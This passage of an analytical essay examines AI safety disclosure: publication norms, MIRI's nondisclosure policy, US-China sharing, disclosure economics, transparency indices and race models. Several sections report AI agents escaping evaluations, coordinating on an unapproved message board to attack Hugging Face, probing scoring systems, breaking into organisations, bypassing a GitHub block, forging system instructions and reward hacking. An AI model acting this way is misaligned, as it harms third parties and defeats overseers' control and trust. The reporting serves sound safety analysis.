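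Knowledge about preventing accidents looks safer to share. In an appendix, Shevlane and Dafoe point out that accidents stem from faults in the technology itself, which developers can correct at the source. A better way of containing test agents is of little use to a terrorist, and other developers are best placed to use it. Sharing this kind of work could provide most of the benefit in the worked example while the more dangerous findings stayed private.

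Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the common excuse that publishing is fine because another group will soon publish the same thing. If every group reasoned this way, they would all publish, so researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. A developer can also choose how much to release. It might describe a finding without the code needed to exploit it, or show the full details only to other researchers.

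Gains in capability are harder to separate out, because a technique that makes a model safer often makes it more useful too. Bucknall and colleagues cite reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer. Testing can also lead to more capable models, because evaluators look for ways to draw out a model's best performance. One of these, telling a model to "think step by step", improved results on many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into some of their reasoning models. A good test of a dangerous ability also gives someone who wants that ability a way to measure progress.

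### A policy of not publishing

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that did theoretical research on making advanced AI safe, went further than most in acting on these worries. Its director, Nate Soares, announced in *2018 Update* (2018) that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI would keep results inside the institute unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety.

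Soares thought it was very hard to predict where a basic insight would lead. If MIRI's results turned out to be like interval arithmetic, which tracks the error in a computer's calculations but doesn't make ordinary calculations faster, he thought MIRI should spread them as widely as possible. But they might be more like probability theory, which can't sort pictures of cats by itself but was central to developing the machine learning systems that do. In that case, publishing them might speed up the development of dangerous AI, and it could take years to find out.

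Soares also believed that secrecy would improve the research. Staff had been avoiding ideas that might advance AI capabilities, often before checking whether the danger was real. Researchers reported thinking more freely at MIRI's closed retreats. Under the new policy, they could share an idea with colleagues first and decide later whether it was safe to publish. They would also spend less time explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders, who Soares thought gained little from these explanations.

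Soares listed the drawbacks MIRI expected from its nondisclosure policy: weaker recruitment, less feedback from outside scientists, slower progress by others and more difficulty convincing donors that the work deserved support. He also acknowledged that the later MIRI released a result, the less time others would have to build on it and the more likely they were to waste effort rediscovering it. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) says the institute had adopted the policy for its research overall.

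In December 2020 MIRI announced that the research directions it had begun in 2017 had largely failed and that it would no longer focus mainly on them. Ambitious theoretical research often fails when it is done openly too, so this doesn't prove that secrecy was a mistake. But because MIRI had withheld the technical details, outsiders attempting a similar approach would not know which parts MIRI had tried or where they had failed.

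MIRI's reasons apply only partly to a company like DeepSeek. MIRI was working on abstract ideas that few engineers could have used in 2018, so withholding them did little harm to other developers at the time. Other developers could immediately use a working test for biological risk or a method of containing agents. DeepSeek also trains and releases powerful models itself, so withholding safety work wouldn't keep it from contributing to AI capabilities. The company openly published the methods that made V3.2 good at reasoning, and those advance capabilities more than the safety work it might withhold for fear of doing so.

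### Sharing with a rival

Nuclear weapons offer a precedent for giving safety technology to an enemy. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised detonation. Each country stood to gain if the other was less likely to set off a weapon by accident, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive details of American weapons. Bucknall and colleagues draw on the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's account of this case in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024).

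Ding argues that more complex safety technology is harder to transfer. Engineers can copy a simple lock from a description, but they learn much about a complicated system through practice and can't write all of it down. Sharing such a system therefore requires scientists from both countries to work together closely, which takes trust and creates more opportunities to give away secrets. After the Soviet Union collapsed, American specialists spent years helping Russia secure its nuclear material. When China asked for help with permissive action links in the 1990s, the United States refused.

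The refusal came despite years of contact on civilian matters. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026), Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, recalls that the two countries worked together on nuclear science, nuclear power and civil nuclear safety and security after relations opened in the early 1970s. China had started late and was eager to learn. The two governments opened a joint nuclear security centre outside Beijing in 2016, but according to NTI, a nonprofit concerned with nuclear threats, strategic competition has since derailed official cooperation in this area. Experts from both countries still met at the centre in July 2026. When relations worsen, transfers that depend on people working together can stop, but published papers stay available.

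AI safety methods probably vary in the same way. A developer could copy a filter's design from a good paper but might struggle to reproduce a difficult biology evaluation without help from someone who had run one. If so, a Chinese company that published all its methods would still pass on less than one that also let its researchers work with foreigners. Such contact is already common outside the companies. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than those of any other pair of countries, and that China has been the most common foreign partner for American AI safety researchers since 2017. But most American safety papers have no foreign co-author.

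Bucknall and colleagues ask which kinds of safety research rivals could do together without much danger. They consider whether the work would advance AI capabilities generally, help a rival catch up, expose sensitive information or give someone a chance to do harm, for instance by planting a hidden flaw in shared software. They judge work on verification and protocols to be relatively safe. Verification includes checking how much computing power a party used to train a model. Protocols include shared standards for safety frameworks, model weight security and incident reporting, and mostly record what the participants already know.

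Shared infrastructure and evaluations looked riskier. This is a problem because evaluation methods are among the most useful things a developer could share. But the risk depends on what is being tested. Testing whether a model can attack computer networks may require secrets about those networks, while testing whether it produces false or biased statements usually doesn't. Rivals could also work together on problems common to all evaluations, such as how to tell whether a model has already seen the answers. The paper compares only the risks of cooperating, so cooperation in an area it describes as safe might still do little to prevent a catastrophe.

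### The incidents of 2026

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between July 11 and 13, 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, before OpenAI had identified itself as the source. OpenAI determined on July 20 that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, according to the technical report it published in August.

METR's investigation, published on August 26, gives details that other developers can use. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation scored them. A developer with quite different models could check whether its own test agents can leave messages for each other and whether any of them probe the scoring system. It would have had reason to worry but would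 not have known what to check if it had learned only that an unnamed model had escaped a test.

Anthropic disclosed its own incidents on July 30. Anadolu Agency reported that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. A malicious software package from Mythos 5 had run on 15 systems. In September, Reuters reported that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth hacking incident.

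The dates don't establish whether OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records, which would be a particularly valuable kind of spillover. Anthropic might instead have found the problem in a routine review or heard from one of the organisations its models had broken into. The reason matters for judging how much harm secrecy did. If Anthropic knew about the problem in April, other developers lost more than three months when they could have checked for similar mistakes. If it found out only in July, it had nothing to share before then, and better monitoring would have helped more than a promise to disclose.

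Bucknall and colleagues noted in 2025 that public databases of AI incidents rely on news articles and so miss whatever companies keep to themselves. They suggested that countries agree on what counts as an incident and who should receive which details. Such an agreement could let regulators compare even the cases that companies didn't want the public to see.

Chinese developers face similar hazards. In The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, the Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke cites a finding by the American company Frontier Security that Moonshot's Kimi K3 exploited a loophole in a sandbox, a closed environment for running software safely, during cybersecurity testing. She also mentions a recent DeepSeek paper, co-written by the company's founder, which warns that agents can behave in untrustworthy ways. The United States and China have agreed to set up a channel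 for reporting AI incidents to each other, but Thorbecke points out that a hotline helps only after something has gone wrong and if the other side picks up. China declined a Pentagon call during the spy-balloon crisis of 2023. She would prefer that companies and researchers exchange safety information directly.

Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, has wondered whether Chinese AI is advanced enough to face the dangers that American companies describe. He suggested that Chinese developers may need to speed up until they can "also feel the risks". They can learn about those risks more easily from incident reports. A Chinese company that read METR's account could look for the same weaknesses in its own tests before it had a model able to exploit them. American companies would benefit in the same way from a detailed Chinese account of a failure they hadn't yet seen.

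## What outsiders can infer from silence

Outsiders have no safety results of any kind for most Chinese models, but they still have to form an opinion about them. A government deciding whether its agencies may use V3.2, for instance, has to guess whether DeepSeek tested it for dangerous capabilities. Economists have studied a similar problem for more than forty years. They ask what a buyer should conclude when a seller could prove how good its product is but says nothing.

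### Why silence should be bad news

Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), considered a seller that knows how good its product is and can prove it at no cost. The seller can stay silent but can't lie. They concluded that buyers should assume a silent seller has the worst possible product, so every seller except the worst will disclose.

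Suppose five AI developers have each run a full set of safety tests. Their scores are 1 (dangerous), 2, 3, 4 and 5 (very safe), one for each developer. The public knows the five scores but not which developer got which, and every developer wants the public to think its model is as safe as possible. If all five stay silent, the public can only assume that each has the average score, 3. That underrates the developers with a 4 and a 5, so they publish. The public now knows that the silent developers have a 1, a 2 or a 3 and lowers its estimate of them to 2, which gives the developer with a 3 a reason to publish.

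| Results still hidden | Public's estimate of a silent developer | Who gains by publishing |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | The developers with 4 and 5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | The developer with 3 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | The developer with 2 |
| 1 | 1 | Nobody |

Economists call this process unravelling. It can happen immediately, because a public that has thought the argument through will assume a 1 from the start.

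If AI developers were in this position, the public should assume the worst about V3.2. Nobody would need to demand transparency, because suspicion alone would lead developers to disclose every result but the worst. Developers in China and elsewhere don't behave this way, and later economists explained why they might not.

### When a safe developer stays silent

Publishing usually does a developer some harm. In *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983), Robert Verrecchia analysed company managers whose disclosures might help competitors, and showed that even a small loss from disclosing stops the unravelling partway. Suppose that publishing hurts each developer in the example as much as losing 1.2 points of reputation. The developers with a 4 and a 5 still publish. The developer with a 3 stays silent, because publishing would leave it with only 1.8, while the public credits a silent developer with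 2. A silent developer's model could now be anything from dangerous to middling. If the loss from publishing is three points, all five developers stay silent, and the public learns nothing from their silence.

Sarah Sun said Chinese companies stay silent because regulators and investors shy away from models with known risks. This could deter even a developer with good results from publishing, because a report that a model failed to help build a weapon still associates the model with weapons. If American companies publish risk reports partly to raise money, as she also said, they lose little by publishing or even gain from it, so an American company's silence should worry people more than a Chinese company's.

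Ronald Dye, in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), dropped a different assumption, that the audience knows there is something to disclose. Suppose there are ten developers. Five have run the tests, with results from 1 to 5 as before, and five have run none. The public can't tell which is which, and untested models would average a 3. The developers with a 1 and a 2 can now stay silent and pass for untested. Seven developers are then silent, five averaging 3 and two averaging 1.5, so the public's estimate of a silent developer is about 2.6. That is better than a 1 or a 2, so neither developer has a reason to publish.

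In Dye's model, a company with nothing to disclose has done nothing wrong, but in AI safety, having no test results may be the main complaint against it, because releasing a powerful AI model without testing it risks other people's safety, whatever the tests would have found. If skipping tests is common, outsiders will also find it harder to spot a company that ran them and hid an alarming result.

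The unravelling argument also requires disclosures to be verifiable. DeepSeek's statement that it carries out safety assessments isn't a disclosure in Grossman's sense, because a company that had done none could say the same thing just as easily. The statement should therefore hardly change outsiders' minds.

### How people actually read silence

Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested the theory in a laboratory, in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). One player, the sender, saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either report it truthfully or say nothing. The other player, the receiver, then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the guess was higher. Reporting was free and receivers knew that the sender had a number, so according to the theory, silence should have meant that the number was 1.

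Senders reported their high numbers but often withheld the low ones. Many receivers weren't suspicious enough of silence and guessed too high, so senders gained by withholding. Senders seem to have understood this, because their stated beliefs about how receivers would react were accurate on average. Receivers did better when repeated feedback showed them what silent senders had withheld.

A game with numbers is very different from a company deciding whether to publish a bioweapons test. But the effect of feedback is worrying. Receivers became more sceptical with practice, and the public gets little of that practice because it almost never finds out what a silent developer's tests showed. Someone who assumes the worst about every silent company will also sometimes be wrong, because a real developer may have a good reason to keep decent results private, while senders in the game had no reason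 to hide a good number.

### How far to lower an estimate

We can work out how much silence should count by using invented numbers. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 60% chance that a developer has done sound tests. Suppose also that a developer without sound tests always stays silent because it has nothing to publish.

If 60 of 100 such developers have done sound tests and 70% of those 60 keep their results private, 42 developers with sound tests are silent. The other 40 developers are silent too, so the chance that a silent developer has done sound tests is 42 out of 82, or 51%, down from the starting estimate of 60%. If only 10% of the developers with sound tests stay silent, 6 of the 46 silent developers have done them, and the estimate drops to 13%. In general, if the starting estimate is p and a developer with sound tests stays silent with probability s, the new estimate is ps /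 (ps + 1 − p).

| Chance that a developer with sound tests stays silent | Estimate after silence, starting from 60% | Estimate after silence, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13% | 4% |
| 50% | 43% | 18% |
| 70% | 51% | 23% |
| 95% | 59% | 29% |

An observer learns little from silence where developers rarely publish, as the bottom row shows. An observer who starts with a 30% estimate that a developer has done the tests lowers it only to 29%. That observer still thinks the developer probably hasn't done them, but almost entirely because of the starting estimate.

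The Future of Life Institute's latest safety index, published in July 2026, finds no binding national rule in China that explicitly addresses frontier AI risks or sets out how developers should assess them. A Chinese developer's silence is weaker evidence that it did no safety testing, because it has no duty to publish the results, but the lack of a duty to test also gives outsiders less reason to expect that it ran any tests. China does require safety assessments of public AI services, but these may cover only whether a chatbot's answers are politically acceptable and polite.

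California's SB 53, by contrast, requires large frontier developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments by the time they deploy a new frontier model. A company that published nothing would be breaking the law, so this case is much nearer the top row of the table.

The example leaves out that a developer without sound tests can publish unsound ones, and that outsiders may not notice. If 8 of the 40 such developers published unsound tests in the 70% case, silence would lower the estimate only to 57%. Publication would also be less reassuring than it looks, because only 18 of the 26 developers that published would have done sound work.

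The other problem arises when a developer is silent about several models in a row. An observer who applied the 70% figure once for each of five models would end up with an estimate of 20%. That would be right if the developer decided separately each time whether to publish. If it has a policy of never publishing, the later silences provide no new evidence, and the estimate should stay at the 51% reached after the first.

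### SemiAnalysis's count of Chinese releases

In October 2026 the California research firm SemiAnalysis tried to measure how often Chinese developers publish safety results. According to a Reuters report in The Indian Express, the firm examined 857 models that nine companies released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. The companies were Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun.

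| What SemiAnalysis found | Releases | Share of 857 |
|---|---|---|
| A published safety result for that specific model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Such a result available at or before launch (included in the 31) | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure | 813 | 94.9% |
| Neither a qualifying result nor "no disclosure" | 13 | 1.5% |

Reuters doesn't explain the 13 in the last row. They probably came with a statement about safety that was too general to count. SemiAnalysis accepted tests of harmful output, jailbreak resistance, toxicity, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities if the developer gave a result for a named model. It excluded general claims, such as DeepSeek's, that a company had evaluated its models or trained them to be safe.

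In 22 of the 31 cases, the results came only after launch. For an open-weight model, that is too late to affect whether people obtain it.

The 3.6% figure is easy to misread, however. Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis searched the model cards, launch notes and technical reports of 741 models intended for products and 116 research models. SemiAnalysis did not count a result for a main model towards that model's other sizes and versions. A company that releases a model in eight sizes, tests the largest thoroughly and publishes all the results would therefore get credit for one release in eight, or 12.5%. A company that releases one model and publishes a single toxicity score would get 100%.

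This strictness has some merit, because a smaller or retrained version may have weaker refusals than the model the company tested, and users of that version would have no results for it. But the rule makes the percentage depend heavily on how many versions a company releases and what it calls them. SemiAnalysis warned against ranking the companies by their percentages for this reason.

The share also depends on the starting date. Releases from 2021 and 2022 came before any company had published a frontier safety framework, when few people expected dangerous-capability results for a new language model. Including them lowers the share but reveals little about what the companies do now.

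There is no American figure to compare with the 3.6%. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports or system cards for some of their major launches, and would surely have a higher share for those. But American companies' share might also be low if SemiAnalysis counted every size, preview and research model they have released since 2021. The count therefore shows that Chinese developers rarely publish such results, but not how much less often they do so than American developers.

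A separate finding avoids most of these problems. SemiAnalysis reported that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public dangerous-capability tests covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. One thoroughly documented flagship model would break that pattern, however many small models the company had also released.

SemiAnalysis stressed that finding no result doesn't prove that a company ran no test. The formula above suggests that observers can infer little about private testing from the count, because the 3.6% publication rate is consistent with an industry that secretly tests most of its models or hardly any. If developers ran sound tests on 60% of the 857 releases, they published results for about 6% of the tested models, and a missing result should lower an observer's estimate of the chance that a given model was soundly tested from 60% to 58.5%.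 If they ran sound tests on only 10% of the releases, a missing result should lower that estimate from 10% to 6.6%. Both calculations generously treat all 31 published results as sound.

### Counting companies instead

Counting by company can give a very different impression of the same facts. The 31 results could have come from a single company or from all nine, so the share of companies publishing safety results could be anywhere from one in nine to all of them. Similarly, a claim that five of ten Chinese developers publish evaluations needn't conflict with SemiAnalysis, because a company counts as publishing once it releases one result for one model, even if it publishes none for its next fifty releases.

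The definition of an evaluation makes as much difference. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) found that only three of the seven companies it covered, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks, such as biological or cyber terrorism. The number would have been higher if any safety benchmark had counted.

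Safety frameworks are easier to count, since a company has either published one or it hasn't. In December 2025 METR listed twelve companies that had. Most are American, but the list includes Naver of South Korea, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Cohere of Canada. None is Chinese. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, the Chinese company Z.ai, then known as Zhipu, and the French company Mistral promised to publish frameworks, but neither had done so by mid-2026. Silence is stronger evidence after such a promise, because a company with a finished framework could have kept its word by posting it. These two probably had no framework they were willing to endorse publicly.

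### How two indices score missing information

Two widely cited indices grade developers partly or wholly on what they disclose, and both have to decide what a blank is worth.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) covers nine companies, using 37 indicators in six areas. The institute's staff collected public evidence up to June 3, 2026, and sent the companies a 35-question survey. Five answered: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, with no fixed weights for the indicators. Each company's overall score is the average of its six area scores on the US grade-point scale, where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0.

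| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B− | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | B− |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | B− |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D− | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | C− | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | C− | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | D− | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D− | D− |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | D− |

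The risk-assessment grade depends mostly on what developers publish about their own tests. The graders received a sheet on each company's flagship model, with boxes for biological and chemical risks, cyberattack, automated AI research, scheming and manipulation. Anthropic's boxes are full of methods and results. The boxes for DeepSeek's V4, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max and Mistral Large 3 are all marked "Not Mentioned". OpenAI also has a blank, for manipulation.

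Z.ai's sheet shows that a developer can publish a test score while disclosing little about risk. The company reported that GLM-5 scored 43.2% on CyberGym, a test of whether a model can find vulnerabilities in real software. The institute noted the score but didn't accept it as risk assessment. Z.ai had presented the score as evidence of a capable product, though it might alarm a safety researcher, and didn't say whether 43.2% was dangerous.

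The grade for current harms relies much more on evidence that outsiders can gather, such as benchmark scores and known incidents. Z.ai and Alibaba each get a C− here, one step below OpenAI and Google DeepMind but above Meta. Both get an F on risk assessment. The difference suggests that a good part of their low overall scores comes from missing documents rather than observed bad behaviour. It doesn't show that they did safety work without publishing it, since a model can refuse rude requests on a benchmark even if nobody ever tested it for biological risks.

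The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it has difficulty telling poor transparency from poor practice. It also can't verify what companies report, so it has to assume that their official statements are true. A developer that did good work in private would therefore score badly on the institute's index, while one that exaggerated in a polished system card might score well. The institute left out practices that nearly every company is silent about, such as how much they spend on protecting model weights from theft. This is fair between companies, but the index can't show whether they are all neglecting something important.

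The graders disagreed about how to interpret missing information. On whistleblowing, some found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation at these companies either. The lack of reports could mean that employees feel free to speak or that they are afraid to.

The institute gave graders background on Chinese regulation and suggested that Chinese companies may make fewer voluntary commitments partly because their government doesn't expect them. By the same reasoning, Mistral's missing documentation should count against it more than DeepSeek's does, because Mistral works under European rules and an industry code that encourage this kind of documentation.

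xAI answered the institute's survey for earlier editions but not for this one. When a company stops a habit, observers know that it was once able and willing to answer, so they can rule out some innocent explanations. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh. Its silence can't take all the blame, though, since the graders also criticised it over Grok's production of sexual images of children.

Stanford's *2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* measures only what companies disclose. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, many of them on topics that have little to do with safety, such as training data, water use and the largest customers. The researchers asked the companies to report on themselves. For six that didn't, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Anthropic, they searched for the information with help from AI agents and checked each item by hand.

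An indicator scores zero if the company gives no information or only a partial answer. Stanford CRFM's sheet on DeepSeek quotes the company's explanation that it used web pages, e-books and licensed data, but gives no point for it because DeepSeek didn't fully separate its ways of acquiring data. A company can, however, earn a point by stating that it used no outside evaluators, or by admitting that it doesn't know its data workers' conditions. Such rules partly solve Dye's problem, because readers no longer have to guess whether the company has anything to disclose.

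The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored highest, at 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored lowest, at 14. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta, three of the most influential developers of open models, averaged 30. Wan and colleagues rewrote the indicators and added new companies in 2025, which may explain some of the fall. But all six companies whose changes they list lost points, from 2 for Amazon to 37 for Mistral.

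Companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher, so the index partly measures how much effort a company put into reporting. IBM's score of 95 doesn't mean its models are the safest. The five companies in the index that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading American developers, all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues think these companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but gain little from a high one. Verrecchia's theory would predict roughly the same thing, that further disclosure isn't worth the cost once a company has disclosed enough to escape suspicion.

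### What Chinese developers admit in technical papers

Chinese companies sometimes publish unflattering results. China Media Project's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* cites a figure deep in DeepSeek's technical papers, according to which its model was up to three times as easy to jailbreak as equivalent models from Alibaba, Anthropic or OpenAI.

Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, searched Chinese developers' 2026 technical papers for misbehaviour by AI agents. He wanted to know whether a Chinese company would tell the public if its agents did what OpenAI's had done to Hugging Face. He found that the companies had all struggled with reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on a task without doing it as intended.

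- DeepSeek gave the most detail. Its model reached the code-sharing site GitHub by another route after the company had blocked access, tried to forge official system instructions and brought down internal systems.
- Xiaomi and Z.ai also reported agents that used the network access available in their sandboxes to look for answers outside the test.
- Moonshot wrote that Kimi K3 sometimes crashed its systems during training, because more capable agents explore more aggressively. It didn't mention any tendency to leave the sandbox in search of answers, although K3 went straight to GitHub in Frontier Security's test.
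- MiniMax was candid about reward hacking in mathematical proofs and chatbots but silent about sandbox escapes.
- Alibaba compared its Qwen3.8 with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Z.ai. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the most inclined to try to leave the sandbox for answers, and Qwen3.8 tried too. Alibaba didn't measure whether the attempts succeeded.

These admissions show that at least some Chinese developers watch what their agents do and are willing to write about it, which makes it harder to attribute every silence to a general culture of secrecy. DeepSeek disclosed that its own model had crashed its systems, so if it had also run biological weapons tests with reassuring results, one might expect it to mention them somewhere. This inference is fairly weak, because engineers may regard a crashed server as an interesting training problem, while lawyers and perhaps officials would have to approve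 anything published about biological weapons.

MiniMax's silence is more suggestive, because the company openly discussed the same kind of behaviour in other settings. Either its agents didn't try to escape, or it didn't check, or it preferred not to say. Moonshot's case shows the risk of choosing the first explanation too quickly, because outsiders later saw K3 do what the company had left out of its account.

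None of the papers reports an agent breaking through a properly configured sandbox or attacking another organisation's systems, and Colville adds that no outside evaluator has produced evidence of such a case. Perhaps none has occurred, but silence is less reassuring in China than it would be in the United States. People learned of OpenAI's attack because the victim disclosed it first. China's 2025 incident-reporting rules require organisations to report serious incidents to the authorities, not to the public, so Colville thinks developers and victims there are both less likely to make an incident public. American law doesn't guarantee public disclosure either, but an American company has more reason to fear that someone else will disclose an incident.

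Even a developer that wants to publish may have to stop. Z.ai kept a public list of software vulnerabilities that GLM-5.3 had found, which the company said included only those already publicly known. It later took the list down, and now says on its website that future findings will appear through state vulnerability databases. Anyone who started following Z.ai after that would find no list and might conclude that the company had never wanted to share one.

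## How beliefs about a rival's safety work affect the race

Safety work that a developer keeps secret can't reassure its rivals. If DeepSeek tested V3.2 for dangerous capabilities, American companies and officials didn't know about it when they made their plans. In Transformer, Hashim wrote that doubt over DeepSeek's testing makes people question whether China takes AI safety seriously, which strengthens the case for American companies to race and cut corners. It also strengthens the case for export controls on advanced chips, because if Americans can't trust China to act responsibly, they have more reason to try to stop its AI development altogether. Hashim regretted both consequences and concluded that countries urgently need enforceable agreements on AI safety.

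He summed up the racing argument by asking, if dangerous models are going to exist anyway, "why not release another?" The argument has some force for misuse, because an attacker who can already download a dangerous Chinese model gains little from an equally dangerous American one. It doesn't work for accidents, because a careless company in Hangzhou doesn't make it any safer for a company in San Francisco to lose control of its own agents.

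### The "but China" objection

Nathan Labenz heard a broader version of this argument so often that he named it "but China." When someone proposes a new duty for American AI companies, others object that China doesn't care about AI safety and will never slow down, so the duty would only help Beijing. Labenz devoted an episode of The Cognitive Revolution to answering this objection after his visit in July 2026.

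Labenz's best counterexample is from 2023, when the Chinese government kept companies from launching competitors to ChatGPT for about six months while it wrote standards for them. Chinese developers still deal with the internet regulator weekly, and sometimes daily. Labenz also cites Xi Jinping's speech at the opening of the World AI Conference, which called for faster progress on safeguards against loss of control. He thinks Xi sounded more worried about AI safety than any prominent American politician.

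This is a good answer to the claim that China will never slow its companies down. It is a weaker answer to Hashim, because the 2023 delay concerned safety as Chinese officials understood it, and Labenz acknowledges that this didn't necessarily include threats to human survival. Labenz also had to rely mainly on speeches, regulations and published papers. If Chinese companies had run excellent tests for bioweapons risks and told nobody, he couldn't have used them in his reply.

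Labenz found that beliefs about American safety also affect Chinese developers. As he understands their thinking, they feel they can focus on catching up because American companies have already released models about as capable as China's current ones, and nothing too bad happened. He puts the gap at roughly nine months. This reasoning is risky when Chinese companies release open weights, because OpenAI and Anthropic kept their models' weights private.

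### When reassurance works

A simple game shows when evidence of a rival's caution should matter. Suppose an American and a Chinese developer must each choose to be careful or to race. The payoffs are invented, and higher numbers are better.

| A developer's payoff | If the other is careful | If the other races |
|---|---|---|
| It is careful | 4 | 0 |
| It races | 3 | 2 |

Each developer does best if both are careful and worst if it is careful alone. If p is the chance that the other developer is careful, being careful is worth 4p points on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, so being careful is the better choice only if p is above two thirds. A developer that puts the chance at 50% expects 2 points from being careful and 2.5 from racing, so it races. If good evidence raised its estimate to 80%, it would expect 3.2 points from being careful and 2.8 from racing.

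Two developers that would both prefer to be careful can therefore end up racing because neither can see the other's caution. Secrecy also gives the secretive developer a reason to stop being careful. Suppose the Chinese developer is careful but knows that its American rival thinks there is only a 50% chance that it is. The Chinese developer should then expect the American developer to race. Against a racing rival, the Chinese developer would get 0 for being careful and 2 for racing.

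Now suppose that racing against a careful rival has a payoff of 5 instead of 3, perhaps because the winner would dominate a huge market. A developer then does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 5 instead of 4 if the rival is careful, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. Even proof that the rival is careful would not change the developer's choice. Game theorists call this second situation a prisoner's dilemma and the first an assurance game.

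Reassurance becomes gradually less useful as the reward for racing alone grows. If racing alone is worth 3.5, a developer needs to be more than 80% sure that its rival is careful for caution to be the better choice. If it is worth 4, even complete certainty would only make the two choices equally good.

### What rivals know about each other's capabilities

In formal models of technology races, information about a rival can make the race more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, which is equally likely to be any number from 0 to a maximum, μ. Each team also chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 to 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and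 causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team gets 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team's AI works, it gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, and a team with an enmity of 1 finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues then calculate the risk when teams know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's. Their formulas give these results for two teams:

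| What each team knows | Chance of disaster if μ = 2 and e = 1 | Chance of disaster if μ = 1 and e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 56% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 42% | 42% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks when that capability is low. When both capabilities are public, the leader takes risks if the other team is close behind. The leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity between the teams, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster.

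Armstrong and colleagues' summary is that more information increases the danger, but they also discuss the exception in the right-hand column. When there is less enmity between teams and they have more to gain from cutting corners, making both teams' capabilities public is safer than letting each team know only its own.

These results concern only information about capability, so they don't show that publishing safety tests is dangerous. In the model, each team can calculate how much safety its rivals will choose, because all the teams are rational and face the same payoffs. The model therefore can't describe a developer whose rivals wrongly believe that it skips its tests. Armstrong and colleagues do note that secrecy about capability could make it harder for teams to trust each other and reach an agreement.

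In that model, the best-scoring team always wins, which is unrealistic for research. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two states. A number called decisiveness sets how much a small lead matters. A state that leads by 0.2 after subtracting its spending on safety wins 55% of the time if decisiveness is 1, and 88% of the time if it is 10. Cutting safety spending is more tempting when decisiveness is 10 because it is more likely to change who wins.

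Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive. When capabilities are public, states that discover they are far apart compete less, but states that discover they are close cut back sharply on safety. In the paper's main simulation, the second effect outweighs the first once decisiveness passes 6. The researchers think races become more decisive as the technology nears completion, so openness that helps early on might do harm later.

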